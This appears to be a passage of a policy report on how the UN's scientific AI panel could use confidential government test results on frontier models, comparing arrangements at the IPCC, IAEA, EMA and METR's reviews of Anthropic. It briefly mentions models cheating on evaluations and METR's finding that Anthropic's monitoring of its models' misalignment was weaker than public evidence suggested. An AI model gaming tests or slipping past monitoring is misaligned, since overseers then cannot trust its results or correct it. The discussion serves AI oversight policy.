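None of the resolution's 12 paragraphs obliges a state or a company to supply data. The closest is paragraph 11, which encourages states, companies, foundations and other donors to support the panel through voluntary contributions. It gives travel support for people from developing countries as an example, so the drafters were evidently thinking of money. Test results could perhaps count as a contribution in kind, but the same paragraph says contributions should be public, which a government with confidential results wants to avoid.

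A stronger clause would have had limited force anyway, because most General Assembly resolutions are recommendations to states and don't bind companies. The European Commission can fine a developer that refuses access to a model, but the panel can only report the refusal, and its reports have to be "non-prescriptive". It could write that no government has published biology results for the leading models, but not that governments should publish them. Pointing out such gaps is probably the strongest pressure it can apply.

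The co-chairs can also address the Assembly up to twice a year. They did so for the first time on 19 June 2026, according to UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), an automatic transcript that may contain errors. Co-chair Yoshua Bengio asked states to keep funding the panel's in-person meetings, but neither he nor his co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, asked for test results.

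The resolution also keeps the panel out of the military domain, but doesn't define "military". This complicates the panel's use of institutes' tests, because soldiers, spies and criminals can all use a model that is good at hacking. Bengio told the Assembly that the panel had left out military applications, but that hacking was a wider security issue because criminals and terrorists could use the same abilities. On this sensible reading, the panel can use the results of AISI's simulated attacks on corporate networks. A government that wanted to withhold a result could interpret "military" more broadly, especially if an intelligence agency had helped with the test. Russia's delegate told the same meeting that the panel should deal purely with non-military uses.

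### The members' duties as UN experts

The panel's members appear to be "experts on mission", the UN's term for people who carry out a task for it without joining its staff. Their duties would then come from the United Nations' *Regulations Governing the Status, Basic Rights and Duties of Officials* (2002). These rules predate the panel, but they apply to experts whom the General Assembly appoints, even those who never sign a contract.

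| Subject | Rule | Consequence for test results |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Members may not seek or accept instructions from a government or anyone else outside the UN | An institute may brief members but may not tell them what to conclude |
| Confidentiality | Members may not pass on non-public information from their UN work, except in the normal course of their duties or with authorisation | The rule covers results that somebody gives the panel in confidence, and it still applies after a member leaves |
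| Business interests | Members with a management role or financial stake in a business that could benefit from their UN position must sell the stake or step aside from the matter | A member who owns shares in a developer may have to stay out of the panel's work on its models |
| Financial disclosure | The Secretary-General may request statements, which remain confidential | Outsiders cannot check who should have stepped aside |
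| Private obligations | UN immunity does not excuse members from their legal obligations | A confidentiality agreement with an institute or developer still binds a member |

The confidentiality rule would probably not reassure an institute. It bars members from disclosing information they learn through their UN position, except in the normal course of their duties. Writing reports is the panel's main duty, so a member could argue that the exception covers publishing an institute's score in one. For any other disclosure, a member would need authorisation from the 193-member General Assembly, which appoints the panel.

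Enforcement is also weak. In an official commentary on the rules, the United Nations concedes that it may be difficult to hold former experts to their duty of confidentiality. At a minimum, it suggests putting a note in the person's file so that the UN doesn't engage them again. That is unlikely to satisfy a developer worried about a leak before a major launch.

The rule on instructions could cause problems if an institute attached conditions to its results. Panel members could probably let AISI check a draft for dangerous details without giving up their independence, but letting it approve the panel's conclusion about a model would come close to accepting instructions from a government. The regulations don't specify which conditions members may accept.

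The panel has had to write its own procedures. The resolution set out no process for defining them, Oweke writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, published in June 2026 by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Governments could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague text. The AI panel's two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs decide on the rules, whereas in the UN's climate and biodiversity panels a meeting of all the member states does.

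Ressa told the Assembly that the panel had safeguards against interference from the start. She listed continuing disclosure of conflicts of interest, confidentiality arrangements, limited roles for support staff, and strict limits on who can see documents or attend meetings. These measures protect the panel's discussions from outsiders and would also give some protection to a document lent by an institute, although she didn't describe any procedure for accepting one.

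There is much less secrecy inside the panel. According to Bengio, the members unanimously agreed that all of them could read the drafts of all seven working groups and attend their meetings. This helps them write a report that covers many subjects, but makes it hard to keep information confidential. The 40 members come from 33 countries, and Oweke counts four whose main job is at a big American technology company. If AISI gave a working group its unpublished results on a Google model, employees of Google's competitors might read about them in the drafts.

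Governments would have a similar worry about each other. Ukraine abstained in the vote on the members because of the expert Russia nominated. According to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, Ukraine's delegate said this person had close links with Russian institutions and managed a leading state-owned bank. An institute that treats its results as a matter of national security would be unlikely to share them with 40 people just because a link to a state doesn't prove that someone would pass on secrets.

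### What each route could yield

Published work is the easiest source for the panel because the panel needs no permission to use it. The panel left most of the institutes' reports unused in 2026, so it could learn more from published work without any new powers. But reading every report would not have revealed the biology results that institutes have withheld.

Governments could also send results to the panel, which the resolution neither provides for nor rules out. If AISI sent a two-page letter with a few scores for named models, and the panel put it on its website, anyone could cite and criticise it. This might be a quicker way for AISI to publish its results than writing a paper. If the letter had to stay secret, the panel could use it as background but couldn't cite it. In either case, AISI would first need to check that its agreements with the developers allowed the disclosure.

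No government offered test results in June. The speakers came from 35 delegations, including Canada, France, Kenya, South Korea, the UK and the EU, all of which take part in the institutes' network. The British delegate supported better access to "scientific expertise, evaluation methods, and shared tools", which would help other countries run tests but wouldn't give them AISI's findings. Other countries wanted more. Uganda's delegate said that developing countries lack the basic scientific infrastructure to evaluate advanced systems, and Morocco's said that governments had until then learned about AI from the companies building it.

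Briefings by institutes have the firmest basis in the resolution, which allows the panel to "consult informally with external experts". In an hour, an AISI tester could tell the members which scores are not comparable, where models had cheated, and which AISI publications the panel had missed. Such a briefing might well have led the panel to add AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview to its box on hacking. The briefings would reveal no secrets, and the members could check everything against public documents.

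A briefing is less useful as a source of new facts. If the tester mentioned an unpublished score, the members could not cite it. The tester would also choose what to mention, and an informal conversation may leave no record of that choice. The EU asked in June how the panel would keep such consultations transparent and free of bias. Bengio had said the panel might set up a mechanism for consulting outside experts and stakeholders. The UK asked for details, but neither co-chair gave any in their closing replies.

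The panel can also approach developers. A UN official expected two-way engagement with private research labs, with safeguards against conflicts of interest, according to Citizen Portal's online summary of a UN press conference, which is only weak evidence. Developers know what institutes have told them about their own models, and they can waive their trade secret claims. So a developer could give the panel a finding that an institute was not free to publish, unless a government had classified it.

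The developer would still select the evidence, as with system cards. The panel could learn more by putting the same question to several companies, because a refusal means more when competitors have answered. But companies that ignored the question would lose only some goodwill.

The last route is through members who have a second role. The resolution excludes UN employees and allows no more than two members with the same nationality or affiliation, but it doesn't exclude people who work for an institute or a developer. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists government and the private sector among the members' backgrounds. Bengio has the most relevant second role, as chair of the International AI Safety Report. (He is also co-president of LawZero, a nonprofit that works on AI safety.)

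A member like this knows the literature and whom to call, and has a sense of which results are reliable. The panel has already drawn on Bengio's work for the Report, as Ressa told the British delegate. Some members may also know about unpublished tests, but they could do much less with that knowledge.

### When a member knows an unpublished result

Suppose the panel's draft states that no AI model has enabled a novice to produce a dangerous virus in a laboratory. One member knows from confidential work with an institute that a model has done so in a trial. The member signed a confidentiality agreement that still binds them under the UN's rules, so they cannot tell the other 39 members.

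Even if the member broke the agreement and told the panel, it couldn't responsibly publish the finding. To tell a strong result from a fluke, readers would need to know how many novices took part, what help they had, and how a similar group did without the model. Institutes also make mistakes, as the network's first joint exercise showed, and nobody outside the institute could catch a mistake in a secret trial.

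The other members would have to take their colleague's word for it. Ressa told the Assembly that the most contested findings need the most evidence, and that the report is therefore "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". A startling claim without a supporting document would be unlikely to get into the report. If it did, and a government or the developer disputed it, the panel would have no document to show them.

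The member still shouldn't sign a sentence they know to be false, because the UN's regulations require honesty and truthfulness. The panel's sign-off procedure allows them to register a disagreement. Bengio said that any disagreement would appear at the end of the report, though nobody had used the option for the first report. But if an expert with known ties to an institute publicly objected to one sentence about viruses, they would come close to revealing the secret.

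A better solution is to ask for narrower wording, such as "no published study has shown that a model enabled a novice to produce a dangerous virus". This statement is true, and any member could propose it without giving a confidential reason. Members can use private knowledge to help keep false statements out of the report, but they can't use it as evidence for what the report does say.

### The vote and American cooperation

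The UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 79/325 without a vote in August 2025. Less than six months later, it approved the panel's 40 members by a vote of 117 to 2, and the United States was one of the two countries against. The other 74 member states abstained, as Ukraine did, or did not vote. The American position was evidently firmer by then, or at least more public.

The vote does not legally prevent CAISI from talking to the panel, but CAISI's staff would take a professional risk by briefing a body whose members their government had voted against. The United States also wasn't among the delegations that spoke in June. With CAISI's public reports on model reviews on hold, the panel should probably expect only the occasional published assessment from CAISI.

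American opposition may also limit what AISI can offer. AISI and its American counterpart have tested several models together, and AISI could hardly share unpublished joint results without asking its counterpart. AISI also depends on American companies for early access to their models. The British government has welcomed the panel, but it has good reasons not to annoy Washington over test scores.

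The US government can't cut the panel off from American evidence altogether. Companies, universities and nonprofits such as METR publish a great deal, and a company may talk to the panel even if its government objects. Without the government's cooperation, the panel mostly loses the results of tests that only a government can run, such as those using classified knowledge of weapons.

After the vote, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said the panel would allow all member states "to engage on an equal footing", whatever their technological capacity (Euronews, 2026). The panel can do that for published science, but not for results that the American and British governments do not publish.

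### Donors, employers and governments

Who pays for the panel and employs its members will also affect whether institutes and developers trust it with their results. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026), published in the British newspaper Byline Times on 25 September, reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest in response. This acknowledgment goes further than Ressa's assurances in June, which were about members and support staff and did not mention donors.

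A conflict of interest is a reason to check somebody's work, but it doesn't show that the work is biased. The panel published its brief on the OpenAI incident four days before the article appeared. The brief probably didn't please OpenAI's investors, although critics thought it was too lenient on the company.

The panel had made itself vulnerable to this kind of story by disclosing little. It named its donors in July, but Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, pointed out that it gave no amounts or conditions and published no declarations of members' interests. They stressed that this was no evidence of capture. (Dignum belonged to the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so this is not a criticism from an opponent.)

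Other scientific bodies vary in how they handle declarations of interests, according to Tucker and colleagues. The European Medicines Agency has a searchable database of its experts' forms, the World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports, and a committee of the climate panel reviews declarations confidentially. The critics favour publishing the AI panel's declarations in full and creating a standing committee that could require members to step aside.

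Publishing members' financial disclosure statements in full would also help the panel get access to test results. Before an institute shares a result about one developer's model, it will want to know which members work for that developer's competitors or own shares in them. It can look up members' employers but not their shareholdings, because the UN keeps the statements confidential.

Negotiators disagreed more about the panel's independence from governments than about its independence from companies. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, recalls that the bloc wanted governments to have a loose link to the panel so they could give it administrative guidance. Richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence, and the resolution contains none. Almost everyone agreed that the panel needed protection from big technology companies,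 but Oweke doubts this is possible when some panel members work for them.

This choice protects the AI panel from political pressure, but it also makes it harder for a government with relevant test results to correct the panel, an effect neither side seems to have intended. In the climate panel, governments review draft reports, so a government that knows a statement is wrong can formally point it out. The process is slow, and critics complain that governments approve the panel's summaries line by line, but it gives officials a regular way to comment on the evidence, which the AI panel lacks.

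The panel's independence from the UN is also in doubt. According to Oweke, member states wanted the panel's support to draw on the expertise of many UN bodies rather than be left to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. Tucker and colleagues report that the secretariat is now in that office, which has its own policy mandate. They want a firewall between the secretariat and the panel's scientific work. An institute that lent the panel a confidential document would also want to know which officials could open it.

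### The Secretary-General's call in November 2026

On 23 November 2026, at an AI safety summit in Barbados, Guterres called on member states to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with credible and independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he said countries needed independent ways to evaluate powerful AI systems and more transparency about serious incidents and near misses. According to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026), countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight.

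The next day he told the Security Council that countries should agree on common baselines for frontier systems and "common methods to evaluate and verify risks". Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he also described the panel as giving all countries the same evidence to work from.

None of these news accounts mentions giving the panel or anyone else access to the institutes' results. Common methods would not provide access, because two governments can run the same test and both keep the score secret. The institutes' network has been working on common methods since 2024 without making its members publish more. Oversight might provide access, since an overseer would need to see some tests to do its job, but Guterres did not say who the overseer would be. It would presumably not be the panel in its present form. UN News (2026) explained in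 the spring that the panel is not a regulator and will not set rules or enforce standards.

His request for transparency about incidents comes closest to a duty to disclose. It would cover events like AISI's July incident, which AISI reported without being required to. It would probably not cover a test in which nothing went wrong but the model proved dangerously good at biology.

Participants at the summit also suggested shared regional pools of computing power, and Barbados' prime minister, Mia Mottley, said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. With enough computing power and trained staff, a group of Caribbean or African countries could test open-weight models themselves, though not unreleased closed ones, and the panel could cite any results they published.

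Guterres won't be in office to pursue the idea, since his term ends in December, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). His one-year deadline falls in November 2027. By then the General Assembly will have begun its 82nd session, when it is due to review the Global Digital Compact and may decide whether to continue the panel's terms of reference. Member states could use that review to add a clause on access to test results, but they would have to settle the question of government influence that they avoided in 2025. In June, India was already urging the panel to keep strictly to its existing mandate.

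## Ways to bring confidential results into a public assessment

Many public bodies have to draw conclusions from evidence they can't fully publish. Nuclear inspectors see inside other countries' power stations, and medicines regulators read companies' unpublished trial data. In 2026 AI developers also began to give outside reviewers confidential material on published terms. These arrangements differ most in how much an ordinary reader can check.

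### Climate science, nuclear material and medicines

The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, lets its authors cite unpublished work on certain conditions. Under its procedures (IPCC, 2018), an author who wants to use a document that isn't publicly available must send a copy to the panel's support staff. Reviewers of the draft can ask to see it, and the secretariat keeps it after publication in case somebody reports an error. Authors can't use scientific results that they know only from a personal communication. According to an IPCC note to reviewers, reviewers request documents through an online form, and the panel later publishes their comments with their names and the authors' replies.

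The rule works better for documents that are hard to find than for secret ones. Experts can register as reviewers by declaring their own expertise, so a document that any reviewer can request is close to public. An institute couldn't share findings about biological weapons this way, but it could share models' scores on hacking tests that it hasn't yet published. The rule also covers papers still under review at a journal. The UN panel could adopt a similar rule without asking the General Assembly, because its chairs and vice-chairs write its procedures.

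A traceable source makes it easier to correct errors. In 2007 the climate panel wrongly reported that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. Critics traced the date through a report by the conservation group WWF to a magazine interview, and the panel withdrew the claim. If an expert had mentioned the date to an author in private, critics could not have traced it.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publishes much less. Its inspectors check records, take samples and review camera footage to find out whether a country has diverted nuclear material to weapons. Its standard agreement with countries allows it to publish only summaries of what it learns, and only if its board and the countries concerned accept them. Details go to staff who need them and, in restricted reports, to governments. The public gets a yearly statement of general conclusions, for example that inspectors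 found no sign of diversion in a long list of countries.

Readers can't check that conclusion, but they know fairly exactly what it means. The agency plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which somebody could make a bomb, which is 8 kg for plutonium. Countries have declared their stocks, inspectors have a legal right to enter, and rival governments on the board see enough to object to a whitewash. Tests of AI models have no agreed unit of danger and, outside the EU, mostly no right of entry. If the UN panel published conclusions from secret test results, it would be asking for the kind of trust the IAEA gets without being able to offer the same reasons for it. (The IAEA's restricted reports also leak. Those on Iran often reach journalists on the day governments receive them.)

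The European Medicines Agency comes closest to publishing the evidence itself. Under a policy it adopted in 2014, it releases the clinical reports that companies submit when they apply to sell a medicine. The company proposes which passages to black out as commercially confidential and has to justify each proposal, but the agency decides. The agency reports that it accepted only about a quarter of these proposals in the policy's first year. It also protects patients' identities and does not release data on individual patients.

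Sceptical researchers can learn a lot from such reports. In 2014 a team from Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence, used reports on the flu drug Tamiflu to conclude that it shortened adults' symptoms by less than a day, and found no good evidence that it kept people out of hospital.

The agency can overrule a company on redactions because the company needs its approval to sell the medicine across the EU. AISI has no such power over developers. Redaction also takes a lot of staff time. The agency suspended most of this work in 2018, as it prepared to move from London to Amsterdam, and didn't resume it until 2023. An institute as small as CAISI could hardly redact hundreds of pages for every model, but it could manage a two-page summary.

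### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In August 2026 Anthropic published a redacted version of its *Risk Report* (2026), an internal document about the dangers of its own models. The report included a long appendix on how Anthropic monitors its models' work inside the company. METR received the internal version, which had examples that the public one left out.

On 20 October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But the withheld examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR could warn readers of the public version about this but couldn't show them the examples, so they had to take its word for how much the examples mattered.

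Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review. According to Jurkovic and colleagues, Anthropic removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to its comments. That is reassuring about this review, but a veto right can make reviewers cautious even if nobody uses it.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Instead, it would give deep access to evaluators, who would publish their results. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that six METR staff now have access comparable to an employee's and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. But the company can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees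 Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

Anthropic used its right to redact within weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the information could help other developers go faster. But METR had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

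METR was also free to disagree with the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but added that those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

With more access, METR could make a better-informed judgement, but readers had less evidence to check it against. This was a particular drawback because METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers gain most from seeing evidence when experts can reasonably disagree about what it means.

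*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) had made that argument in September. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, wants outside evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible. Outside scientists would still have to trust that the evaluators weren't lying, but not that they had judged hard scientific questions correctly. Publishing the evidence would also expose evaluators who were incompetent or too friendly to the company. Cotra accepts that there are limits, and notes that METR did not share its prompts or code from that investigation. The November assessment fell well short of this ideal. Even so, a reader who knows that most of the best evidence is missing is better off than one who reads in a system card that outside findings were "consistent with" the company's own.

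### The Paris Call

Several governments and companies signed the Paris Call on 9 November 2026. The text, which the Dutch government published on Government.nl as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), commits them to early warning systems and recognises the value of sharing timely information about serious incidents and other signs of coming harm. The alerts would pass between companies and governments, and neither the Report nor the UN panel is listed as a recipient. The signatories have agreed only to explore whether a new mechanism for cooperation would help. An alert could reach a minister within hours, but the Report couldn't cite it until somebody published it.

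More importantly for the two assessments, the same document commits the signatories to publishing the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and creating a public repository for them. The repository could include the results of stress tests. However, the text doesn't define "non-sensitive" or set a deadline, so each signatory can presumably decide what to leave out. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the agreement lacks effective enforcement.

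It is slightly unclear who has promised what. The Dutch list has nine countries, including the UK and Japan. The Canadian list, as reported in Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026), has six and omits both the UK and Japan. The text was open to new signatories, which may explain the difference. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI are on both lists, while the United States, Google and Meta are on neither.

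| Arrangement | Who sees the data | What the public gets | How a reader can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC rule on unpublished sources | Authors, and reviewers who ask | The finding and a full reference | By registering as a reviewer; the secretariat keeps a copy |
| IAEA safeguards | Inspectors; governments receive restricted reports | General conclusions | Can't check the data; relies on rival governments to object |
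| European Medicines Agency | The agency | Clinical reports with the redactions it accepts | By reanalysing the published tables |
| METR's assessment of November 2026 | METR's evaluators | A judgement, some evidence and a statement about redactions | Partly; can see where the judgement rests on hidden evidence |
| Paris Call alerts | Companies and governments | No promise to publish | Can't check |

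### A standard summary of every test

Institutes could fulfill the Paris Call's promise to publish findings with a one- or two-page summary of every test they run. To be useful to the Report or the UN panel, the summary would need to give the model's name and version, the date, the subjects tested, whether the safeguards were on, and how much computing power the testers allowed. It would also give the result, or state that the institute had withheld it and why. The institute could add whether its conclusions depend on anything it left out. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) includes such a statement for four competing companies, so the practice doesn't depend on one developer's goodwill.

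Even the summaries without scores would help, because they would show how many tests institutes ran. Suppose system cards mention six government tests in a year, all reassuring, and the summaries show that institutes ran 20. The assessors would then know that they were missing 14 results and could word the Report's conclusions accordingly.

A developer might respond by refusing to let its models be tested. This is a serious risk because AISI can't compel testing, and Anthropic has already withheld one model from it before release. But Anthropic and OpenAI have signed a text that includes a promise of publication, and it would be embarrassing for them to withdraw access because an institute had kept that promise. Regular summaries would also make a refusal visible, since a leading model would be missing one. This argument is weaker for Google and Meta, which haven't signed the text.

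Withholding a result can also hint at what it was. If AISI normally published its biology scores but withheld one, readers would guess that the model had done alarmingly well. AISI could avoid this by publishing all its biology scores, publishing none, or publishing each one after the same delay.

### Delayed release

Institutes could also publish results a fixed time after reporting them to the developer. Google's security researchers, for example, normally give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details.

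The cost is that the evidence gets older. With another three months, the average result would be 11 months old instead of eight when a yearly edition of the Report came out. At a doubling every 4.7 months, the length of hacking task that models can complete would by then have grown by a factor of

2^(11/4.7) ≈ 5.1,

compared with about 3.3 without the delay. That could make the Report's picture of hacking badly out of date. An institute could reduce the problem by publishing on the day of the model's release if the developer had already fixed any weaknesses, and a Key Update could pick up results that just missed the yearly edition.

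The alternative to delayed publication is often no publication at all. The biology findings that AISI withheld in 2024 concern two models that newer ones have long since overtaken, so there can't be much commercial reason left to keep the findings secret. A delay doesn't make dangerous details safe to publish, though, so the institute would have to leave those out however long it waited.

### Pooled tables for the assessors

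An institute could also calculate combined figures to answer a question from Bengio's team or the UN panel. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* pools results too, but AISI chose which figures to include. If an institute produced a table on request, the assessors could ask for the comparison they need.

Suppose that an institute tests five models, each from a different company. It measures how well they answer hard biology questions, on which human experts score 60%, and how long a specialist needs to get past their safeguards. These numbers are invented:

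| Model | Biology score | Hours to get past safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| P | 82% | 10 |
| Q | 61% | 1 |
| R | 58% | 6 |
| S | 55% | 4 |
| T | 34% | 2 |

The pooled version gives a mean and median biology score of 58%, with a range from 34% to 82%. Two of the five models beat the experts. For the safeguards, the median is four hours and the range is one to ten. The pooled version is already much more informative than the mean alone, from which a reader would think that models are slightly worse than experts and not learn that one is far ahead of them.

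The pooled table still doesn't show which biology result belongs with which safeguard result. P scores highest on biology and is also the hardest to break. If P and Q swapped their safeguard results, P would take only an hour to break. That would be far more alarming, but every pooled figure would stay the same. The assessors could ask for an extra line, such as "of the two models that beat the experts, one took an hour to break". This would be the most useful line in the table for a government. But P's developer, which knows that its own model took ten hours, could work out from it that the only other model above the experts is easy to break.

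Companies can work out more than that, because each knows its own score. The five biology scores add up to 5 × 58 = 290. Subtracting the published lowest, median and highest scores leaves

290 − 34 − 58 − 82 = 116

for the other two models together. Q's developer knows that its own model scored 61, so the other must have scored 55. It now has the complete list of scores, though without the names. If the institute rounded the mean, Q's developer would get a less exact answer.

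An outsider can identify a developer if four of the models are on sale and P is not. The outsider tests the four, gets a total of 208 and subtracts it from 290, which leaves 82 for P. Each measurement might be off by three points because of differences in set-up, so P's score could be anywhere from 70 to 94, which still shows that P is well ahead of the others.

Updating a published average can also reveal a confidential score. If the institute adds a sixth model and the mean rises from 58% to 60%, readers can calculate that the new model scored 70% (6 × 60 − 5 × 58). If only one company launched a frontier model that month, they can also tell whose score it is.

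Statistical offices have the same problem with figures about small industries, and often refuse to publish a total if only two companies contribute to it. An institute could similarly add models in batches and publish counts instead of averages. "Two models beat the experts and three did not" is fairly safe to publish. But if all the models fall on the same side, a count reveals each model's result, as when AISI reported finding weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it tested.

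A more basic problem is that neither the assessors nor their readers can check a pooled figure. The network's first joint exercise showed how easily an average can hide a software error. A second institute could recalculate the table from the original scores before the assessors used it, and someone could keep those scores on file, as the climate panel's secretariat does with unpublished sources. For the Report, it would be better to keep a copy with another member of the network than with the secretariat, because AISI hosts the secretariat and would be holding the scores needed to check its own results. The developers would have to allow AISI to share them.

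### A reading room for a few authors

A few authors could read the full results in a secure room, without taking copies away. The UK's Office for National Statistics similarly lets accredited researchers analyse confidential records in a secure environment, and checks their results before they leave it. METR's staff at Anthropic also work on the company's equipment.

Authors who had read the full results could spot a misleading average or a badly designed test and stop the Report from stating something false. But their readers, like METR's, would have a judgement and only part of the evidence. Saying that "two of our authors have seen the data" would also be close to citing a personal communication, which the climate panel bans for good reason.

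The arrangement would also divide the UN panel's members, all 40 of whom currently have the right to read every draft. The British government would presumably clear a Canadian more readily than a Russian, and the members it turned down would have to take their colleagues' word about evidence they couldn't see. The panel could choose the readers itself and seek a balance of regions, but AISI could still refuse to admit them. I don't see a good reply to this objection within the panel's present structure. Bengio's team has fewer such difficulties, because its members already have different roles and nobody expects them all to see the same material.

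Leaks are a smaller problem than they first appear. Attackers do target organisations that hold developers' secrets. In 2026 they stole a key to publicly available models from METR and later probed its systems, including by trying unsuccessfully to reach internal data (METR, 2026). METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses. Confidential results would be harder to steal from a room where nobody can copy them than from 40 laptops. A reader could still disclose what they had seen, though, and the UN could do little to punish them.

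### A publication clause in new agreements

Institutes could settle most of these questions before a test begins by writing the right to publish into their agreements with developers. METR's terms with Anthropic are a useful starting point. The clause could let the developer request redactions within a fixed time but not block the conclusions. The institute could always be free to disclose that it had redacted something and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. The agreement could also let the institute share results with the Report and the UN panel without asking each time.

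If the developer revises its own document after a test, the institute should be able to respond. METR (2026) did this in May with an earlier Anthropic risk report. It published its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences, and promised another update if Anthropic's final text changed METR's opinion.

Developers might refuse to sign, or offer their models only to the institute with the mildest clause. The second seems more realistic, since a company could still claim that a government had tested its model. The network's members could prevent this by adopting the same minimum terms. Anthropic's agreement with METR is evidence that a leading developer will give up its veto, at least to a small nonprofit that can't regulate it.

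Anthropic's November redactions show that, even with such a clause, a developer could remove most of the evidence for a conclusion it can't block. The European Medicines Agency avoids this by deciding which redactions to accept, and the first year's figures suggest that companies ask for far more redactions than they need. An institute could seek the same power, or agree with the developer on a neutral person to settle disputes. AISI would probably have to bargain for that. The US government could insist on it, but might still withhold the results itself.
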